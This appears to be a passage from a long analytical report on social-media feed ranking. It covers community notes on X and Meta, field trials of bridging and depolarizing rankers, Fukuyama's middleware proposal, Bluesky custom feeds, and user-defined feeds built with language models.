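The main argument for requiring cross-group agreement is that people will stop believing notes if they often see ones they consider biased. Wojcik and colleagues feared that bad notes would harm the community and Twitter's reputation. Their survey of readers fits this argument: the bridging algorithm made notes more acceptable to Republicans, the group most suspicious of fact-checkers.

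People's behavior on X supports this too. Slaughter and colleagues found that after a note appeared, reposts fell by 55.1% for right-leaning posts and 41.8% for left-leaning ones. Right-leaning audiences evidently didn't ignore the notes. But X showed only notes that both sides approved, so we can't tell from this how people would react to notes that one side rejected.

Twitter may have had some room to lower its threshold. The minimum score for notes in the April 2022 survey was below the score needed for public display, yet the notes still reduced belief on average, and 64% of users found them helpful. But some notes could have been poor even if the average was good, and a survey that shows people a few notes can't measure how trust would change over months. A platform could measure this by showing lower-scoring notes to a random group of users and later asking whether they trust notes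 in general.

### X and Meta in late 2026

X still uses Community Notes, but people no longer write most of the notes that its users see. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to a report by the publication Indicator that Mündges cites. AI writers can respond quickly and keep contributing when their notes fail, but they don't solve the problem of disagreement, because a note still needs support from both sides.

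Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with notes. It adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Engadget's *You can now sign up to be a contributor* reports that contributors must be adults with an account more than six months old, and that notes can have at most 500 characters.

By September 2026, Meta had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 published notes. More than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July. Mündges points out that there is only one published note for every 28 contributors. Many contributors may only rate notes, so this ratio is weak evidence of how well the scoring works.

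The most detailed outside count comes from the month before the US midterm elections. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026), Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes from a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard. Meta told him it publishes an average of 240 notes a day. About a quarter of the notes he collected concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not let fact-checkers flag under the old program. But many notes added opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. The scoring allows this because people from both sides can agree that a comment is helpful even if it corrects nothing.

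Meta says it now labels twice as many US posts a day with notes as it once did with fact-checks. At 240 notes a day, the old program would have labeled about 120 posts a day. In the European Union, where fact-checking continues, Meta applied fact-check labels to 49.34 million pieces of content in 2025, or about 135,000 a day. The EU's larger market can't explain such a gap. For the old US program, Meta is probably counting only posts that fact-checkers reviewed themselves and leaving out copies that its software labeled automatically. Mündges says each copy of a false post needs its own note under Meta's system.

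On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing user-written notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. People can sign up and write notes, but the public can't see them yet, and fact-checking continues for now. If Meta is satisfied with the results, it will consider publishing notes and phasing out the fact-checkers, according to a company statement quoted in GeekWeek's *Nowy plan Mety wywołał oburzenie ekspertów. Użytkownicy ocenią, co jest prawdą*. Boursorama's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine* reports Meta's claim that notes often appear faster than fact-checks did, but gives no figures on speed.

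Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its content policies, had advised caution in March. According to *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026), the board warned that the algorithm finds whichever division among users best explains their ratings. In some countries, that division might be over a popular soccer player rather than politics. Notes would then need approval from rival fans, and a political camp with enough fans on both sides could get its preferred notes shown without the other camp's approval.

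The board also said Meta had promised to release data "on par" with X's. By November, Meta's public dashboard linked to only about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. Outsiders therefore can't run the same checks on Meta's apps that researchers have run on X, such as counting rejected notes or looking for coordinated raters.

### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok announced its version, Footnotes, in April 2025. It uses its own bridging algorithm and requires every note to cite a source. The company kept its fact-checkers, according to Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes*. When the notes became visible in the US that July, nearly 80,000 of TikTok's roughly 170 million American users had qualified as contributors, as The Star's *TikTok launches crowd-sourced debunking tool in US* (2025) reported.

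YouTube began testing notes on videos in June 2024 for English-language users of its mobile app in the United States. YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* suggested using notes to say that a song is a parody, that a newer version of a reviewed product is available, or that old footage doesn't show a current event. These subjects are mostly uncontroversial, so agreement should be easier to find. TechSpot reported that, as on X, people rate the notes and a bridging algorithm selects which ones to show. In November 2024, YouTube announced in its list of updates that eligible viewers could add notes.

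Both programs remain much more limited than Meta's in that neither company introduced notes to replace its existing checks. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's co-chair still named TikTok and YouTube among the platforms adopting crowdsourced notes.

### What a note does to a post's rank

Meta told its Oversight Board that authors get no strikes for posts with a note, and that a note doesn't affect a post's "distribution or monetization". A misleading post can therefore keep its reach and any advertising income. TikTok also said that Footnotes would not affect a video's ranking or whether it could appear on the "For You" page, the app's main feed.

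When Meta switched to notes in the United States, it also dropped the ranking penalty for posts that fact-checkers had rated false. The penalty protected even people who would never have read the fact-check, while a note can help only those who see the post and read the correction. Mündges adds that readers may have to tap "more" to see the full text and open a pop-up to reach the sources.

Notes can still affect ranking indirectly. If people stop liking and sharing a post, the system should predict less engagement and rank it lower. On X, this effect seems modest, since views after a note fell by only 13.5% while likes and reposts fell by almost half. Some of that fall in views must have come from people sharing the post less, whether or not its ranking changed.

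A very late note may even bring a post more attention. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that posts that waited more than 47 hours for a note then got 13.6% more new views and 27.0% more new replies than otherwise expected. The researchers caution that they can't say the delay caused this. But if a feed gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, as Twitter's published code did, the extra replies could move the misleading post up.

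## Field trials of bridging signals in the main feed

Companies and researchers have also tried using bridging signals to rank posts in the main feed, not only to choose notes. One method counts a post as bridging if people on both sides like it, whatever it says. The other evaluates only the text, using a classifier for traits such as curiosity or respect.

To rank posts by approval from both sides, a company has to know who usually disagrees with whom and wait until enough people on each side have reacted. It can score a post's text immediately, but a respectful tone doesn't guarantee that the other side will welcome the post.

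### Approval from mixed audiences at Facebook and X

In 2020, Facebook studied comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience. According to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, these comments tended to be of much higher quality than those that drew engagement from one side. The signs of quality included less engagement with bullying and more "affiliative, helpful, and respectful language". Part of the difference may reflect the subject of the comments rather than any effect of the mixed audience, since a comment about a recipe will attract people from both parties and little bullying anyway.

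Facebook seems to have used bridging as well as studied it. Stray and colleagues, citing a leaked document, list comment ranking at Meta among its past uses. They don't say how much weight the signal had, how long Meta used it or how it affected engagement.

X's Community Notes team began a similar test on ordinary posts in June 2025. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that X chose some participants for their range of viewpoints, based on their past ratings of notes, and the rest at random. When a post's early likes looked promising, X asked these people to rate it. They could say, for example, that it made a meaningful point, that it was funny or that it didn't interest them. X wanted to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like.

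The ratings did not affect a post's reach during the pilot, though X said they might later help to "spotlight" posts, according to Social Media Today. The Community Notes account announced a further step on 24 July, and The Express Tribune's *x introduces experiment using community notes to identify popular posts* quotes part of the announcement. X doesn't seem to have published any results since, and it isn't clear whether the ratings have ever changed the order of anyone's feed.

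### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Outside researchers can't see who liked what across a whole platform, so their trials have relied on the text of posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) looked for hostile posts, the opposite of bridging ones. They used a list of eight attitudes from earlier research, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A language model counted how many of these attitudes each political post expressed, and the researchers classed posts with four or more as hostile.

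The participants were 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The trial took place in July and August 2024 and lasted ten days. A browser extension made no changes to the feeds for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own side to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group.

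People who saw less hostility ended up 2.1 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became 2.5 points colder. The margins of error were about 2.0 and 2.3, so each result is only just significant. But the two effects were similar in size and opposite in direction, and answers to short surveys inside the feed moved in the same directions. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each change with about three years of the national rise in polarization. About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few could have tailored their answers to what the researchers hoped to find.

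The experiment changed only a small share of the posts participants saw. They viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The first group saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the second roughly four more. Adding four hostile posts seems to have had about as much effect as removing 15, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

Reducing hostility also lowered anger and sadness while people scrolled, but these effects were gone in the survey after the trial. The researchers measured feelings toward the other party only once after the trial, on the following day, so they don't know how long the change lasted.

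Accounts of the effect on engagement differ. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. According to ScienceBlog, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged with the posts they saw at slightly higher rates. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports a slight drop in engagement.

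### Five ranking methods on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues published in March 2026, was larger and longer. They invited researchers to propose ranking methods, and expert judges helped select three. The team added two of its own, based on classifiers that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had trained on human ratings of about 12,000 online comments. Jigsaw had announced the classifiers in 2024 as an experimental addition to Perspective, its service for detecting toxic comments.

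The final sample was 9,386 American adults. The team randomly assigned 2,729 of them to a control group and between 1,312 and 1,444 to each method. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension sent the first few dozen posts in each person's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds to the researchers' server, which returned an altered feed. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same delay and came back unchanged.

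- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by their average score on six traits: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same average but subtracted half of a toxicity score and half of a score for divisive persuasion, which covered traits such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political 20% of posts with ones that contradict expectations about a party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. GPT-4o selected them and screened out low-quality or strongly partisan posts.
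- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that both an average Republican and an average Democrat would supposedly find valuable, interesting and engaging. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated each side's rating from 1 to 5. A post needed at least 3 from both.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the person had seen before. They could make up at most 15% of the feed.

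The subtraction in the second method can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose an angry personal story averages 0.6 on the six traits and scores 0.5 on both toxicity and persuasion, while a mild question averages 0.3 on the traits and scores zero on both of those. Uprank Bridging puts the story first. The second method gives the story 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.1 and the question 0.3, so it puts the question first.

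Diverse Approval comes closest to what X tried, but it used a model's predictions of approval instead of actual likes. Stray and colleagues didn't systematically check those predictions against people's opinions, so none of the five methods tests actual agreement between users.

### What changed, and which methods changed it

Across all five methods, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, which averaged about 40 points on a 100-point scale, narrowed by about 1.5 points. An index of people's experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. The index combined questions about whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content that was "bad for the world".

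People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The table shows each method's effect. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the usual 5% level.

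| Method | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
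| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Promoting constructive posts had little detectable effect in the trial until the researchers also demoted hostile ones. Together with the result from Piccardi and colleagues, this suggests that demotion accounts for much of the effect, although the difference between the two Jigsaw methods isn't statistically significant. But Add News reduced polarization about as much without removing or demoting anything.

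Add News did not increase people's knowledge of the news, which was its designers' main goal. Although there was no overall effect on knowledge, across the five methods scores on a quiz about recent headlines fell by about 0.15 standard deviations among people who weren't Democrats and rose slightly among Democrats. The researchers examined many subgroups, so this difference needs confirmation, but a company would want to know about it before launching any of these methods.

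Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline in experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that both may have displaced posts people valued. That could be true of Challenging Stereotypes, but Add News only inserted posts. The wording of the index may explain part of the Add News result, because someone who sees more reports about wars and crimes can truthfully say they saw more that was bad for the world, even if the reporting was good.

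### How strong the evidence on polarization is

The average effect on polarization has a margin of error of about 0.024, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.05. The researchers also tested about ten main outcomes. By a rough calculation, the effect on polarization would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests, though the finding of a worse experience would be. The effect on polarization is more plausible because all five estimates of it are in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a change in that direction.

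The 1.5 points in Stray and colleagues' trial and the 2.1 points in the earlier ten-day trial measure different things, although Stray and colleagues describe them as similar. The 2.1 points are a change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 points are a change in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. About half of that change seems to have come from people cooling toward their own side, so the longer trial probably found well under half the ten-day trial's effect on warmth toward the other party.

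The researchers equate the 1.5-point change with two and a half years of rising polarization. In standard deviations, it is closer to one year's rise. The 2020 test of chronological feeds could have missed a change that small.

One-off attempts to reduce polarization, such as a conversation with someone from the other party, shift feelings by an average of 5.4 points, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite. They argue for using feed ranking because it can reach every user and continue indefinitely. The trial gives some support for lasting effects, since people answered the final survey in January, after three to four months of altered feeds. The six-month trial also included recruitment and at least two weeks in which nobody's feed changed.

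### Whether it can be done without losing engagement

The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement". The changes in time spent were small in minutes because participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook in the tracked browser, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. In relative terms, time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit and rose by about 11% on X. Total time on the three platforms fell by about 2%, which is not quite significant. Facebook would hardly consider a 7% loss small, since YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos looked like a mistake after a far smaller one.

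Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the best evidence for the subtitle. It reduced polarization, had no significant effect on people's reported experience and left total time across the three platforms about the same. But time fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X, and these competing companies don't earn money from time spent on each other's sites.

The pooled figures for time also seem to reflect only two of the five methods. They are almost identical to the combined results for the two Jigsaw methods (−0.369 minutes on Facebook, +0.319 on X and −0.195 on Reddit). This is probably because the statistical model compares people only with others who enrolled at the same time and had reached the same stage of the trial on the same date. The other three methods started about a month later, which would have left them with almost no matching controls. A simple average of the five separate results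 gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit, which cuts the gain on X by more than half. The pooled figure for polarization comes from a simpler model and doesn't have this problem.

The gain on X depends on a minority of users. Before the trial, the typical participant tracked on X spent about 13 seconds a day there, while the average was nearly 6 minutes. The gain disappeared when the researchers excluded everyone who used X for more than five minutes a week. When they excluded everyone who had used X at all, the estimated effect on polarization fell to 0.015 and was no longer significant. The smaller sample partly explains the loss of significance, but the lower estimate suggests that changes to X may have caused much of the depolarization.

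Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds only on X, and people with less hostile feeds reportedly used it less. Stray and colleagues found that people used X more under four of their five methods. They conclude that a platform's current ranking may not maximize engagement. This is plausible because a company can try only a few of the possible ranking weights. However, the two trials' results conflict, so they are weak evidence that X would gain users' time by changing its ranking.

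The extension worked only in desktop browsers. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so some could have spent most of their time on phones, where their feeds hadn't changed. About half reported more than 90 minutes of social media a day, while the extension recorded 8.5 minutes on the three sites. The unchanged phone feeds probably weakened the effect on polarization, as the researchers argue. But they also can't tell whether someone who spent less time on Facebook in the browser used it less overall or switched to their phone. The extra time on X could likewise have replaced time in the X app.

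Dropout was high, but it threatens the comparison less than it might seem to. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, about 7,700 left the final sample, mostly by removing the extension within a week. The new rankings hadn't started by then, so they can't have caused these departures. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, but treated and control participants answered the follow-up surveys at about the same rate. The losses do make the sample unusual. The team screened more than 250,000 people to find participants willing to keep a stranger's software in their browser for months, and people who tolerate that may also react more mildly to an altered feed.

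A platform could avoid most of these problems by running the test itself, on phones as well as computers, and measuring the effect on daily users. None of the three platforms took part in the trial, and Stray and colleagues don't report that any of them plans to adopt a method. They also don't name any platform that uses Jigsaw's bridging classifiers to rank its feed. Jigsaw helped pay for the two methods that used the classifiers, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

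### Bland posts and the political middle

When X announced its test, Engadget's headline, *X tests... centrism*, reflected a common worry that the easiest way for a post to win approval from both sides is to say something nobody minds or to take a position halfway between the parties.

Diverse Approval could admit a post that both sides would rate 3 out of 5, but not a post that one side would rate 5 and the other 2. The excluded post might be a demand for rights that most people on one side currently reject. The method also favored posts with a higher score from the less enthusiastic side, so a high score from the other side couldn't compensate for a low one.

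Coleman, the head of Community Notes, told Axios that there is "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues". If so, a platform can find posts that are both substantive and popular across party lines. X's questions could help, because they distinguish a post that makes a meaningful point from one that is merely funny.

Stray and colleagues answer that their goal is to make conflict more constructive, not to "eliminate conflict or enforce consensus". This reply fits the Jigsaw methods better than Diverse Approval, because a fierce argument against abortion can score well on reasoning and respect even if no supporter of abortion rights approves of it. It fits Challenging Stereotypes less well, because that method removed posts whose framing was strongly liberal or strongly conservative.

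The trial gives mixed evidence on whether such feeds are dull. Under Diverse Approval, time on X fell by about 17%, and likes, replies and other actions fell by about a quarter. But everyone's posts came from the same pool and weren't matched to their interests, which could make any feed duller. Under Challenging Stereotypes, these actions rose by well over a third, though people also reported a worse experience. Posts that cross party lines can evidently get a reaction.

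### Reducing hostility as a political aim

A more basic objection is that a company shouldn't adjust how its users feel about political parties. In Hendrix's *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024), an interview with Stray and Ravi Iyer, the interviewer suggested that platforms are making "social engineering decisions". Iyer, who used to work at Meta, replied that "not making a choice is still a choice", and that ranking political posts by engagement isn't a natural state of affairs.

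Iyer is right that no ranking is neutral, but this doesn't show that any particular alternative is legitimate. Each trial's rules reflect a view of good politics. Piccardi and colleagues count opposition to bipartisanship as one of their eight warning signs. Some people oppose compromise with the other party on principle, and a post that says so needs only three more signs to be moved down the feed. Jigsaw's definition of moral outrage covers anger at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards, which describes many protests against real injustice. Jigsaw's second method lowers such posts whether or not the anger is deserved.

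Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, answered the related charge of censorship by telling Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything". Participants could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling, but most didn't, judging by the 91% fall in their exposure to hostile posts. Reordering is less drastic than deletion because anyone looking for a post can still find it, but the difference is small for someone scrolling normally.

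It also matters whether lower affective polarization is worth pursuing. Stray and colleagues link affective polarization to intolerance, weaker democratic norms and political violence, but acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence for some of these links. Their own trial changed how people felt about the parties but had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence. If half of that change came from people liking their own party less, some of them might not consider it an improvement.

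Participants in both trials had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. A platform that made such a ranking its default would apply it to users without asking them.

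## Ranking chosen by users: middleware and Bluesky custom feeds

Users could choose who ranks their feeds, instead of the platform picking one ranking rule for everyone. A Stanford University working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed this in November 2020. Platforms would still host accounts and posts, but competing outside companies would decide what each user saw and in what order. The group called these companies' software "middleware" because it sits between the platform and the user.

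Fukuyama told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that big corporations have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what to amplify or suppress. In an interview with ProMarket (2020), he argued that middleware would work better than antitrust remedies. Breaking up Facebook could leave several smaller companies that each rank posts for all their users, whereas middleware would let two people on the same site use different rankers.

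In *The Future of Platform Power*, Keller gives examples of what people might choose. A group affiliated with Black Lives Matter could offer a racial-justice lens on YouTube, a trusted news provider could add fact-checks to Google News, and Disney could run a G-rated version of Facebook.

### Objections to middleware

A ranker has to read posts to rank them, and many posts on Facebook are meant only for friends. A user can agree to share their own data with an outside company but can't agree on their friends' behalf. Middleware could be limited to public posts, but then it couldn't rank much of what friends and family write. It could instead run on the user's device, so friends' posts would never reach the outside company. However, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, note that a recent tool of this kind struggles with complex recommendation algorithms.

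It isn't clear who would pay for middleware, since the platform earns the advertising money and the middleware company runs the servers. Tech Policy Press reports that Fukuyama suggested governments require platforms to share revenue. The proposal would then depend on new laws, including rules for how outside software connects to a platform.

Ranking at scale is also expensive. Facebook's prediction models learn from the behavior of billions of people, and a newcomer would have neither the models nor the data. Middleware can instead reorder posts that the platform has already selected, as the browser extensions in the polarization trials did. This costs much less, but users still see only posts that the platform's system picked.

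According to Fukuyama's reply to critics, *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), several of them argued that middleware wouldn't reduce toxic content and might make it worse. People could choose rankers that showed them only their own side. Tech Policy Press summarizes Fukuyama as answering that suppressing harmful but legal speech isn't a proper role for policy in a free society and would be technically very difficult anyway.

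That addresses what governments may do about like-minded groups, but not whether middleware would create more of them. The Twitter audit suggests it could, because the timelines built from users' own answers had the highest share of political tweets from the user's own side. But those timelines were less angry and less hostile overall than the engagement-ranked ones, mainly because they had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Users who chose their own rankers might therefore be grouped more with like-minded people but see less hostility.

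### How a Bluesky custom feed works

Fukuyama cited Bluesky, then a project backed by Twitter's chief executive, as a precedent. It has since become an independent social network with more than 45 million users, and in 2023 it introduced custom feeds, whose ranking rules anyone can write. Zhou and colleagues consider these the first large-scale use of middleware for ranking. A feed reaches its users in four steps:

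1. A user finds the feed through search or another user and pins it to the app's navigation bar.
2. Each time the user opens the feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's server.
3. The server returns an ordered list of post identifiers, without the posts themselves.
4. Bluesky fetches the text, images and author names, applies its moderation labels and the user's own blocks, and displays the result.

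The feed's creator therefore controls which posts appear and in what order, but can't rewrite them or switch off Bluesky's moderation. A simple feed sends everyone the same list, while a personalized one uses the user's identifier to look up who they follow or what they have liked.

Bluesky puts no constraints on the list of posts a custom feed returns, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed that recommends posts about academic papers. Its researchers inserted a consent notice into every current user's feed for the next five visits. Another feed operator could insert advertising or propaganda the same way.

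Most creators use free third-party tools such as SkyFeed, Graze and Bluesky Feed Creator instead of writing a program. SkyFeed hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. Creators usually select posts by keyword, so a gardening feed might collect every post that contains "gardening" or a tulip emoji. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 creators and two developers of such tools, and some creators said they didn't fully understand their matching rules and tried not to change them.

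The feeds in the interviews used a variety of rules:

| Feed | Which posts it shows |
|---|---|
| Board games | Any post with the hobby's keywords, even if the author has never heard of the feed |
| News | Posts from a list of vetted news organizations |
| Art | Posts by artists below a certain number of followers |
| Crowdsourced | Any post to which someone replies with a particular keyword |
| Personalized | Posts selected for each user, partly from whom that user follows |

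Keyword feeds are easy to abuse. One creator described sellers who add the ten most popular hashtags to every post to get their Amazon links into as many feeds as possible. Creators respond with blocklists and with labelers, which are services that mark posts as belonging to categories such as spam or AI-generated images. A list of approved accounts keeps such sellers out, but it also excludes newcomers until the creator adds them.

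### How many people use custom feeds

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 custom feeds by 41,955 creators. Their data included 31.8 million active accounts, or about 760 for every creator. Bluesky doesn't reveal who has pinned or opened a feed, so they counted the users who had liked it.

About 44% of the feeds had no likes at all. The other 49,069 were distributed as follows:

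| Likes | Share of liked feeds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 77.0% |
| 11 to 100 | 20.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 2.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.2% (121 feeds) |

Half of the feeds with at least one like had three or fewer, and the most popular had 50,757. All these feeds together had about 1.32 million likes. If every like came from a different account, about 4% of active accounts would have liked a feed. The real share must be lower because some accounts liked several.

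Likes are an imprecise measure of use, so the share of people who use custom feeds may not be under 4%. Someone can open a feed every day without liking it, or like it once and never return. Many of the accounts may also be dormant, in which case the share who have liked a feed would be higher among regular users. One creator said that their feed had to serve a million people at once during major events, far more than the number who had liked any single feed. Public data can't show how many people regularly choose a custom feed over Bluesky's own.

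Most feeds show little sign of a community. In 78.8% of them, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked or replied to any of its most recent posts (up to 500 per feed). In feeds where the creator also posted, the typical post got about 12 likes, reposts and replies, compared with 1.6 in other feeds. Zhou and colleagues link this to creators' efforts to build a community. But the people who liked or replied to a post may have found it elsewhere on Bluesky, and creators may be more likely to post on subjects that are already popular.

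### Volunteers and server bills

Creators mostly run their feeds as an unpaid hobby. Many of those interviewed set up a rule and left it alone, while others welcomed new members, removed spam and settled arguments. One had sent thousands of messages to promote a feed and called this unsustainable. Seven creators wanted Bluesky to help people find feeds, and one complained that new users saw the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English and many about the United States.

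Few feed creators earn anything. Graze lets them sell advertising at a price they set, and the creator of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 this way over a year. Ads made up about 2% of the feed, and the creator donated roughly half the money to projects that develop Bluesky's underlying technology. Other creators objected to making money from other people's artwork. One also pointed out that anyone can copy a simple hashtag feed and offer it without ads.

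The tools cost more to run than most feeds. One tool hosts thousands of feeds, and its developer had relied for two years on about 150 donors and a single $1,000 grant from Bluesky. When use surged around the US elections, donations no longer covered the cost of the servers. Bluesky Feed Creator charges for advanced functions and inserts an advertisement for itself after every 100 posts.

Volunteers have kept middleware running without the revenue-sharing law that Fukuyama wanted, but mostly in its cheapest form, keyword matching. Running a personalized ranker for millions of people costs far more. Thousands of feeds can also lose their host if one volunteer loses interest.

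### Behavioral data and the most popular feed

Bluesky itself offers a chronological feed of posts from accounts a user follows and a personalized feed called Discover. Discover can draw on clicks and views, which outside developers couldn't see for a long time. These developers could tell that a user had opened their feed and liked a post at about the same time, but not whether the user had liked the post in that feed.

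Bluesky has since begun to give feed creators more data. A creator with a personalized feed told Zhou and colleagues that he now received the same detailed data as Bluesky's Discover feed and could finally do "real recommendation work". By September 2026, an outside developer's personalized feed, For You, had become the most liked custom feed on the network. Zhou and colleagues see this as a return to the centralized, personalized feeds that middleware was supposed to let users avoid.

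That judgment seems a little harsh, because For You's users chose it and can replace it with a tap, whereas Facebook users can't have another company rank their feed. Its popularity suggests that many people who object to a platform's control over ranking still want a system to learn their tastes. They may also want a different formula from Discover's, but a count of likes doesn't show that.

Posts on Bluesky are public, so reading them doesn't violate friends' privacy. Better recommendations bring back the privacy problem because they also use clicks and views, which reveal things people never chose to publish. One tool developer disliked having several organizations learn about his actions and worried that someone would eventually use the data for personalized advertising.

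Users also have little protection against a feed's creator. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another warned that somebody could secretly buy a popular feed and use it to push an agenda. Publishing the exact rule would make such changes visible, but spammers could then see which words to include. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing examples of the posts a feed includes and leaves out.

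### How often people use the controls they have

If few people use custom feeds, that would be consistent with the low use of ranking controls on other platforms. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2022 research finding that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the ranked feed.

Platforms have tried to get more people to use these controls by introducing them at sign-up, prompting people at certain points in a session, or putting a button on every post. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold. If 0.5% of its users had used a control before, that increase would bring the share to 5%, and the other 95% would still get the company's default. Changing a default reaches many more people, as Instagram found when it hid like counts.

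People may be unhappy with the default ranking even if few of them change it. According to internal Meta documents, young users found it overwhelming to change their notification settings. Pressing "not interested" also has no obvious effect on the next few posts, which gives people little reason to press it again. Still, a right to choose a different ranker, like the EU's right to a feed not based on profiling, will probably change little for most people if they have to go looking for it.

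### Ranking a feed by chosen values

Language models have made it possible to offer controls that don't depend on keywords. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people rank their own X feeds by values such as caring, achievement and novelty. The system uses 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle with conflicting values on opposite sides. A language model estimates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the user chooses how much weight each value gets. The system then adds up the weighted estimates for each post, much as an ordinary value model adds up weighted predictions of clicks and comments.

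Suppose a user sets the weight on caring to 2 and the weight on achievement to −1. A post thanking a nurse might score 0.8 on caring and 0.1 on achievement, for a total of 1.5. A post announcing a promotion might score 0.1 on caring and 0.9 on achievement, for a total of −0.7, and would appear much lower in the feed.

In two experiments, 141 and 250 participants compared the original feed with one ranked by their values and had to say which was which. They could tell the feeds apart, but this became harder as they adjusted more values at once.

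The researchers compared the order of posts in 188 of the re-ranked feeds with X's order and found an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.06. Tau is the share of pairs of posts that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.06 means the rankings put about 53% of pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

A random shuffle would also have a correlation of about zero with X's order, so the figure doesn't show whether the value-ranked feeds were better. People's ability to recognize these feeds is more useful evidence, because they couldn't have recognized a random shuffle. But people who recognize a feed as caring may not want to read it every day. The method also only rearranged posts that X had already selected.

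### Feeds described in ordinary language

Users can also describe the feed they want. In *BONSAI*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a request like "thoughtful posts from climate policy experts" into a Bluesky feed. A language model suggests sources and criteria, the system collects posts from those sources, and a model scores each post against the criteria. The user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order, and can edit every stage.

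Fifteen Bluesky users tried it over several weeks. They found new material and filtered out posts they considered irrelevant or toxic, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. They also wanted to see why a post had appeared, so they would know which instruction to change.

People may not know what to ask for until they see what they get. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the articulation gap. One participant asked for sports news but forgot to mention the leagues they followed, and got mostly soccer. The researchers therefore had a language model interview people about the purpose of their feed, the subjects they wanted and the qualities a post should have, such as tone. People also rated how important each answer was.

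In the main study, 400 people first wrote a description of a feed on their own. Half then did the interview, and the other half wrote a second description using instructions that covered the same points. Everyone then compared the top 20 posts from their two feeds, which both drew on a pool of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts.

| Second feed built from | Preferred the second | No preference | Preferred the first |
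|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

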